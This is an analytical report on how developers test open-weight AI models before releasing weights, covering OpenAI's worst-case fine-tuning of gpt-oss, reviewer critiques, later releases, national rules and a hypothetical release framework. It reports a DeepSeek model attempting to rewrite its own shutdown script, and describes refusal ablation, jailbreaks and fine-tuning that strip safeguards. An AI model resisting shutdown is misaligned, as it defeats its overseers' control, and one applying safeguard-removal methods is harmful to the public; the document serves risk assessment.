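The zeros on the simulated networks leave some room for doubt because OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Such a high rate is unlikely if the models failed even with hints, but OpenAI's two documents conflict on whether they did. The model card reports that no model succeeded with hints, while Wallace and colleagues imply that some did.

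The researchers also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying again. They fitted this formula to the results on professional-level puzzles:

share solved within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated tries to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 tries are worth 10 independent ones. By this estimate, the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed. None of the other methods OpenAI tried to improve the cybersecurity results, such as imitating a stronger model's successful solutions, added more than four percentage points.

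### Comparisons with o3 and with open-weight rivals

Wallace and colleagues argue that the retrained gpt-oss is less capable than o3, which was itself below the High threshold. They separately argue that other open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology, so releasing gpt-oss would add little. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they conclude that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

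The first argument is stronger on OpenAI's own tests than on outside ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four tests covering virology, dangerous pathogens, molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. Based on these tests, longer design tasks and questioning by hand, SecureBio judged the model less reliable and less thorough than o3. If OpenAI judged o3 correctly, a model equal to o3 would still be below the threshold, but with no extra margin for error.

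For the second argument, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. No single open-weight model was best at everything. The retrained gpt-oss matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how and was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in published protocols. On the unpublished protocols, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three, both before and after retraining. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to test. OpenAI relied heavily on those two models when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do, so the comparison would have supported that conclusion less well before they were released.

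The comparison is open to criticism because OpenAI did not retrain the rivals, but this makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. Suppose a retrained gpt-oss scores 50 and an untouched rival scores 45. If retraining would raise the rival to 48, the true gap is two points rather than five. As long as retraining wouldn't lower the rivals' scores, the measured gap is an upper limit on the real one, and Wallace and colleagues reasonably treat it as one.

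The scores don't measure how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, which also matters to an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in this. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker might prefer it to a larger model with the same score.

### How close the test came to the worst case

Even a developer attacking its own model can miss the worst case, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have missed it. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have gotten better results by having a model delegate parts of a task to copies of itself. They also did not train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training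 data.

OpenAI's attack also relied mostly on reinforcement learning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that a worst-case analysis cover everything a downstream user could do to the weights, including pruning them or merging them with another model's. Reinforcement learning was probably the strongest single method available to OpenAI, but an attacker can combine methods and has no deadline.

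A more basic problem is that most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The long-form questions were the only ones the released model refused in substantial numbers. The others ask about skills that both a malicious project and ordinary biologists would need. SecureBio, which supplied four of the tests, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. A model that can't find the errors in a protocol would probably be a poor laboratory assistant, so the low scores are somewhat reassuring, but the high scores are harder to interpret.

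The researchers also ran all their experiments on a version of gpt-oss from shortly before the end of training, which they report had similar abilities to the released model. This weakness is minor compared with the others, because an attacker with a large budget would retrain either version heavily.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its method before the release. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

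METR (2025) published its own account, which shows that the review led to improvements. An early version of the published-protocol test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also added the training data on protocol errors and reported how the model did with only its refusals removed, so readers could tell whether the model was unwilling or unable to answer.

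METR's most serious criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

The verdict could depend on which baseline OpenAI uses. METR says o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. One of those three was presumably the test of practical know-how, where models had passed the 63% baseline but not the 80% one. Outsiders can check that the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the criteria they can't check how close either model was to the threshold.

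OpenAI explained why it declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to drop the published-protocol test from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because no other test gave the same information. Another was to have the model attempt every test several times and use the best attempt. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing so on the rest.

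The third was to estimate what someone could do with a closed model and gpt-oss together, using gpt-oss for whatever the closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the estimate would show little about real malicious tasks. That is true of its tests, but it also means they could not measure one of the more realistic ways of misusing an open-weight model.

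The review had tight limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, or to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a company that retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed one comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

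### How the result has aged

Most of the comparisons quickly became outdated. In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on current versions of the four tests it had used for gpt-oss. The model outscored nearly every human expert who had taken them, and it was the first OpenAI model to outscore all the experts on the virology test. GPT-5.6 Sol then set new records on three of the four tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

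These are closed models, but the best open-weight models are now only months behind on general tests, and o3 came out in April 2025. A retrained model no better than o3 would now be well behind the leading open-weight models. A new open-weight release would more likely exceed o3 before anyone retrained it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold, and developers would then need new safeguards.

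A model's refusal to do a task still doesn't show that it is unable to do it. In one of SecureBio's newer tests, a model has to get around the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A version without refusals set a new record on the test, although its method would be inconvenient to use in practice.

OpenAI has also applied the 2025 result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of models it made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify content. It ran no new worst-case tests, reasoning that it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable as far as the models' own abilities go, since an attacker could just as easily start from the original gpt-oss.

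Wallace and colleagues estimated what a skilled team could make gpt-oss do with the training data, tools and helper models of mid-2025. A team attacking the same weights now can use better tools and have much stronger models write its training examples. The 2025 scores might therefore underestimate what gpt-oss can be made to do today, though an attacker with that much skill would probably start from a newer model.

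## What developers report and what rules require

In their March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's gpt-oss whose developer had published the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. Few official rules require developers to run such a test, and developers can meet some of the rules that mention safety testing by using prompts alone.

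### Ten popular models

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of ten popular open-weight model families for any mention of five kinds of safeguard. A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's training, abilities and limits. To select the models, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a model in 2025, and chose each one's most popular model from that year.

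| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Even the first row's count of six overstates how much developers reported about data filtering. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 contained one to three sentences on it, while the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section. Some of the six described filtering only the data used for safety training late in development, which does little to keep a model from learning dangerous facts in pre-training. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and for GLM-4.5, an ancestor of GLM-5.3, mentioned none of the five measures.

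The survey measures how much developers wrote about their safeguards, and a developer can write at length about a poor filter. Developers may also have run tests that they didn't report. Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the lack of reporting: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without reporting it, or effective versions don't exist yet. The third reason is plausible for tamper-resistant training, but it doesn't explain the missing tampering tests, because OpenAI had already shown that a developer can run one.

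Incentives probably explain more. A developer that fine-tunes its own model to remove refusals will almost always succeed, and would then have to publish a result that looks much worse than a competitor's refusal rate. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may have judged their releases safe, but outsiders could not check their reasoning.

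Outside researchers can fill part of this gap by downloading the weights and testing them, but only after the model is released, which is too late to influence the release. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers of open-weight models hinder good-faith testing of their safeguards through legal terms or technical obstacles.

### Four releases from late 2026

The survey covers models from 2025. Since August 2026, Zhipu, Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon have each released the weights of a much more capable model.

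The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October. It reported that, in a prompt test, the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public collections, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and the model complied with every harmful request in one set after Anthropic removed its safety restrictions. The 87% alone could therefore make the model seem better protected than it is. The three tests used different requests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such large differences. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". They also mention an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities that CAISI, the US government's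 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on September 17, after the weights were released.

A refusal rate also depends on which requests the tester thinks a model should refuse. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score almost no points on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws because they decline the task. Mistral advertises that Large 4 will do it. The choice is defensible because defenders need to do this kind of work, but it means a model can refuse most "malicious" requests and still give a lot of help with hacking.

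Mistral also offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on October 6 and held back the weights for about three weeks. It planned to use that time to have security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack a version "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Such a test shows more about what a downloader could obtain than a count of refusals does. But it differs from a tampering test, because Mistral decided how much moderation to remove, whereas an attacker would remove as much as possible and might then train the model further.

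Mistral also kept training the model during the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, rose from 28% to 41%. What the partners learned from the early version may therefore understate what the released one can do.

Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less able to attack computers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, credits the company with describing frankly how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

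This is better evidence than a refusal rate because it concerns what the model can do. But the launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, and leaving hacking out of the later training can't remove what K3 had already learned. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government agencies judged K3 able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it and given it initial access. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

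So K3.1 Pro may have lost the skill, or it may still have it in a form that a little fine-tuning would restore. A test of the released weights can't distinguish these cases, but a fine-tuning test could. Outsiders can't settle the question from the training data either. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, notes that the original model card does not disclose the pre-training datasets or how Moonshot collected them.

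Amazon released Ergo on December 1. The main results table in its announcement (Amazon, 2026) compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks of coding, science and office work, none of which tests safety. Amazon presents customising the model with one's own data as a main attraction, so it expects customers to change the weights. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so safety tests after ordinary customisation are relevant to Amazon's customers as well as to the public.

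The table sets these releases beside gpt-oss. "Unclear" does not mean that the developer ran no such test.

| Model | Prompt test of refusals | Test after changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Reported by the developer | Reported by the developer |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Reported by competitors; unclear for the developer | Reported by a competitor; unclear for the developer |
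| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Reported by the developer | Unclear; partners had access to a version with reduced moderation |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Unclear; the developer measured hacking ability | Unclear |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

At least one practice has changed since the survey. Mistral and Moonshot both ran their models as hosted services before publishing the weights, Moonshot for about 11 days. A delay like this lets a developer find faults while it can still fix them, although 11 days is a short time to find rare ones.

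### European law and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed binding rules. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these extra ones.

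Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. At about six operations per active weight per token, its training would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after roughly 34 trillion tokens. Whether the model passes the threshold therefore depends on how much text and later training it received.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A developer could argue that a thorough set of jailbreak attempts is adversarial testing. The article doesn't mention changes to the weights.

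The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. It also requires testers to match the efforts realistic attackers could make to bring out a model's abilities. Attackers can fine-tune a model with open weights, so testing one only with prompts would be very hard to reconcile with the code.

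The word "sufficiently" can be read strictly or loosely. No published safeguard added after training has withstood a persistent attacker with the weights, so a strict reading would rule out open release of any model whose safety depends on refusals. A looser reading would allow release if the model's abilities were harmless enough without refusals, and OpenAI made roughly this argument for gpt-oss. Mistral and Amazon were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were not on the initial list, though the Act itself applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market.

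European rules apply less to people who modify a model afterwards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, so its threshold would be about 700,000. Refusal ablation uses a negligible fraction of that. Someone who removes a model's safeguards therefore usually stays below the threshold, and only the original developer has a duty to consider that risk in advance.

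### American rules, state and federal

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 warned that publishing a model's weights creates security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". The order defined the powerful models it covered by their abilities, even if the developer had fitted safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities. A perfect refusal score would therefore not have exempted a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

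The order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for a report on models with widely available weights. The NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government not to restrict such models for the time being, because the evidence didn't justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with agreed thresholds, and act if the risks grew. The report didn't require developers to run prompt tests or tampering tests.

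The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published drafts of AI 800-1, a voluntary guide for developers on managing misuse, in July 2024 and January 2025. The drafts advise developers to consider which attackers are likely, test with access and resources comparable to those attackers', and treat the publication of weights as very hard to reverse. A developer of an open-weight model who followed this advice would have to consider fine-tuning, so a prompt test alone would probably not be enough.

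California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but lets developers choose their tests. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A company whose framework relied on prompt tests could apparently comply by running them.

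SB 53 explicitly requires developers to secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and unauthorised changes, but this doesn't help once they have published the weights. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could matter more. A developer who cited a refusal rate as proof that an open-weight model couldn't assist an attacker would risk both being wrong and breaking the law.

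Sun Media, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework in August for major developers to have new models checked before public release. According to the report, the framework excludes open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Excluding open-source models is odd on safety grounds, because a check before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

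### Chinese standards

China has an official pass mark for refusals. TC260-003, a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets out how to test generative AI services. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300 at random, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

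This prompt test is well designed in some respects. Random sampling allows a statistical conclusion about the question bank, and the second set of questions helps detect excessive caution. But a model can pass while answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. The test also examines a public service, including any filters the provider runs around the model. Most of the unwanted content it covers is political, discriminatory or otherwise illegal in China, and little of it concerns weapons or hacking.

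The document's requirements for model behaviour therefore consist mostly of a prompt test, and separate rules cover training data. It does not require any test of how the model behaves after someone downloads and changes it. Chinese officials are aware of that risk. Version 2.0 of the country's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists the risks that flaws in open models could spread to systems built on them and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones.

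In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on AI. ChinaTechNews reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. These rules depend on what a technology does, so a model would not be exempt because it refuses harmful requests. However, AsiaOne reported the same month that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. A general model with strong hacking skills might therefore be easier to export than a specialised tool with the same skills.

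### The British advice on full-access audits

The clearest official statement about edited weights comes from AISI, which has no power to enforce it. AISI calls a worst-case test of the model's abilities after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Auditors need full access to the model to run this test. AISI's researchers rate such audits, which measure the risk, and the filtering of training data, which reduces it, among the most important techniques they reviewed. They also suggest releasing models in stages, publishing detailed documentation, and keeping high-risk systems closed.

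The table compares the official texts. Where the wording is general, the last column is a matter of interpretation.

| Text | Legal force | Is a prompt test alone enough for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding above a threshold | Arguable |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Almost certainly not |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Advice to the US government | Sets no test for developers |
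| NIST AI 800-1 drafts | Voluntary | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | Possibly, if the developer's framework relies on it |
| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary | Open models reportedly not covered |
| China's TC260-003 | Used to assess public services | Yes for refusals, with separate rules on data |
| AISI's advice | None | No |

### What hosting platforms can check

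Most people get open-weight models, and modified copies of them, from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face does not require uploaded models to pass a prompt test or a tampering test. Its rules concern content and purpose, so it can remove a model advertised for breaking into computers while thousands of models that don't refuse requests remain available.

Even these rules are hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues note that platforms can struggle to find models that break their policies. They cite a 2025 investigation by the journalist Emanuel Maiberg, who found that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models for making images of real people without their consent. Many of the models had been copied from another site that had banned them.

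A platform could try to trace modified models back to their originals, but existing methods compare models in pairs. A set of 10,000 models contains about 50 million pairs, and a large platform may receive thousands of new models a day. Merged models, which combine the weights of two or more others, are even harder to trace because they have several originals. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current marks undetectable.

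To enforce a licence, a developer also has to find copies of its model and establish where they came from. Some developers release models under their own licences, such as the dedicated Amazon licence for Ergo on Hugging Face. A licence can forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, and a company with a reputation and assets will usually obey it, but it will have much less effect on an anonymous uploader. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to request access before downloading, which gives the developer a list of names but no control over what those people do next.

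Prompt tests could help a platform screen new uploads. Sending a few dozen harmful requests to each one would quickly reveal most models that no longer refuse, and it would take far less computing than fine-tuning every model. The platform would still need people to review the results, because base models, which have never had refusal training, would also fail.

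## Using the tests to decide whether to release weights

Most official rules let developers choose their own tests and decide what the results mean for a release. With an open-weight model, the developer needs to know how much harm someone could do after changing the weights, both now and in later years. Six steps lead from test results to a decision:

1. Measure the model's dangerous abilities after the strongest tampering the developer can manage.
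2. Compare the result with a danger threshold chosen before the test.
3. Add a margin for better attacks in the future.
4. Compare the model with those already available, after tampering with them in the same way.
5. Count tamper resistance only as an added cost to a stated attacker.
6. Use prompt tests to estimate harm by ordinary users.

The example below applies these steps to Heron, a hypothetical model. All its scores are invented.

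The developer first has to say what kind of attacker it has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to do this before they test, as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. This would stop developers from choosing an attacker afterwards to suit the results.

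The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, sorts attackers into four groups, from ordinary users, who never modify weights, to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. It warns against considering each group alone, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Suppose Heron's developer therefore plans for a skilled team with $100,000 and three months.

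### Ability after tampering

Heron refuses 995 of 1,000 harmful requests in a prompt test. Before any edits, it scores 38% on a test of 400 biology questions, harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Refusal ablation raises the score to 46%, because Heron had declined some of the questions. Further training on biology text, combined with a search tool, raises it to 54%. No other attack does better, so the developer uses 54% when deciding whether to release the weights.

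OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case abilities of Inkling, the company's open-weight model.

Suppose the developer set the threshold at 60% because, in earlier trials, novices did noticeably better at laboratory work when they had help from models scoring above that level. Real developers rarely have such direct evidence. Heron scored 54% on 400 questions, so the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 points, and its true score could plausibly be as high as 54 + 1.645 × 2.5 ≈ 58%, just under the threshold.

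The developer has to repeat this for each kind of danger, because a model that is mediocre overall may lead in one area. DeepSeek gives this reason in a policy it published on December 3, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI.

DeepSeek will also test each candidate for open release without the filters that surround its hosted service. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. But removing the filters is a weaker test than tampering with the weights, because it leaves the model's tendency to refuse intact.

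### A margin for attacks nobody has tried yet

Even a careful tampering test can miss the best attack. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The developer can't recall published weights if someone later finds a better attack, so it has to allow for that possibility before releasing them.

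One way to estimate the margin is to attack an old model again. Suppose a year ago the developer's previous model scored 40% after tampering. The same weights, attacked with today's tools and training data, score 46%. If attacks on Heron improved at the same pace for two years, they would add 12 points. The developer publishes the weights only if

score after tampering + sampling error + margin < threshold

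For Heron, the left side is 54 + 4 + 12 = 70%, well over 60%. With only six months of improvement, it would be 54 + 4 + 3 = 61%, still over 60%.

The two-year margin is a judgement. The weights stay public indefinitely, but attacks on any one model will probably improve more slowly over time, and an attacker five years from now would probably start from a newer model. The margin needs to last until society has better defences or until Heron no longer gives attackers anything they can't easily get elsewhere.

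The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open-weight model and no filter or account check stops them. A lower threshold can serve the same purpose as a margin, but a developer who uses both should make sure they cover different risks.

This step will become harder to pass as models improve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still rely on other safeguards because Claude is a closed model. An open-weight model with the same test results would fail any rule that required a clear margin.

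### Giving rivals the same treatment

Suppose the best open-weight model already available is a hypothetical rival called Rook, which scores 44% as released and 52% after Heron's developer tampers with it in the same way as Heron. Heron scores 54% after tampering, so it is about two points ahead, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 400 questions. Comparing the tampered Heron with Rook as released would overstate the gap as ten points.

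The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A developer who compared Heron as released (38%) with Rook after tampering would conclude that Heron was far less capable.

A fair comparison would require retraining every rival of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity for that, but they narrowed some of the differences. They included a research tool from Perplexity, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see what a rival could do with a web browser. For closed models, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests.

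Ease of use matters as well as the scores. Thinking Machines Lab writes that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether people could misuse Inkling more easily because it handles images and audio, is easy to customise, or is widely accessible. Hardware requirements also limit who can run a model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for running GLM-5.3, more than most home computers have. A model with the same score that ran on a laptop would make the ability available to many more people.

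### A refusal score that changes nothing

Heron's developer could add a safeguard that raises the cost of the best attack from $50 to $1,000. The stated attacker has $100,000 and would still reach 54%, so the safeguard wouldn't affect the decision whether to release the weights.

Refusals matter even less here. The table compares Heron with an otherwise identical model that had much weaker refusal training.

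| | Heron | Same model, weaker refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.5% | 60% |
| Biology score as released | 38% | 45% |
| Biology score after tampering | 54% | 54% |
| With sampling error and two-year margin | 70% | 70% |
| Threshold | 60% | 60% |
| Below the threshold? | No | No |

An attacker who removes the refusals gets the same model in both cases, although a buyer comparing the first rows would think Heron much safer. Raising Heron's refusal rate to 100% would not change the 70%.

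The prompt test still helps with the sixth step. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 prompts from ordinary conversations and finds three harmful replies. That suggests about 1,000 harmful replies per million conversations, although with so few failures the true number could plausibly be from 200 to 2,900. If many of the harmful replies involve suicidal users, the developer has a good reason to improve the model before anyone uses it, hosted or downloaded. A successful improvement would make Heron safer for those users but would not change the biology result.

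### The dispute over marginal risk

Heron fails the absolute test but adds almost nothing to what Rook already offers. People disagree about which result should decide the matter.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. They reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say how large that added risk was. They list innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power as benefits of open models.

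Comparing scores is not enough to measure marginal risk. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to specify the threat, examine the risks and defences that exist without open models, then present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Heron's two-point lead might be harmless if existing defences work equally well against both models, but it could matter a great deal if it came from the one skill attackers lacked.

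The best argument for releasing Heron is that an attacker will use the best model available. If the developer withholds it, the attacker uses Rook and loses at most two points of ability, while honest users lose all the benefits of open weights, including researchers' ability to study Heron's internals and companies' ability to run it on their own machines. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, also warn that keeping some models closed might concentrate a lot of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing that concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

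Open models can also help defenders. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a potentially cheaper way for companies to find weaknesses in their software. Zhipu launched a code-scanning service alongside it. It is unclear whether this outweighs the help to attackers. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

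Critics of the marginal approach object that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models "a moving target". Suppose every developer releases a model if it scores no more than three points above the best one available. Seven such releases could raise the best available score from 40% to 61%, past Heron's threshold, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

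Wallace and colleagues concede this, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any obvious jump. The concession is significant because the marginal comparison was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss.

Commercial interests make the argument harder to judge. *Media Monitor* describes a public dispute between Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours more caution. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

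Some of the disagreement disappears when the two tests apply to different cases. If the new model's score after tampering is below the highest among models already public, releasing it doesn't raise the highest available score, and the marginal argument is strong unless the new model is much cheaper or easier to use. If its score is above that, the release does raise the highest available score, and the developer needs an absolute limit to keep small increases from adding up.

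DeepSeek's policy roughly follows this logic. Models weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given area can go through standard procedures. Those that match or exceed it need further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company requires documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin for models in the top tier, which match the best closed ones. However, ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the margin. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the most important decisions.

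The tiers can also be hard to apply. According to Zhipu's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6, but it trailed both at exploiting flaws. A policy like DeepSeek's could put such a model in the top tier or below it, depending on which test the company considered more important.

Better evidence could change minds on both sides. A randomised trial could give novices either the new model with its refusals removed or the best existing tools, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks. Much better results with the new model would weaken the case for releasing models like Heron. So would a documented attack that depended on an open model and that existing tools could not have supported. Critics should worry less if several generations of more capable models gave novices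 no advantage in such trials, or if defenders consistently used new open models to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### Between closed and fully open

Heron's developer has options besides publishing the weights now or keeping them secret forever. The table lists four, with invented numbers.

| Option | Effect on the decision about Heron | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
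| Hosted access only | Filters and account checks work, so the 70% no longer decides the matter | Mostly |
| Staged release | The developer learns more about abilities and misuse before publishing | Until it publishes the weights |
| Delay until defences improve | The threshold rises from 60% to 75% | Until it publishes the weights |
| Release of a filtered version | The score after tampering falls from 54% to 41% | No |

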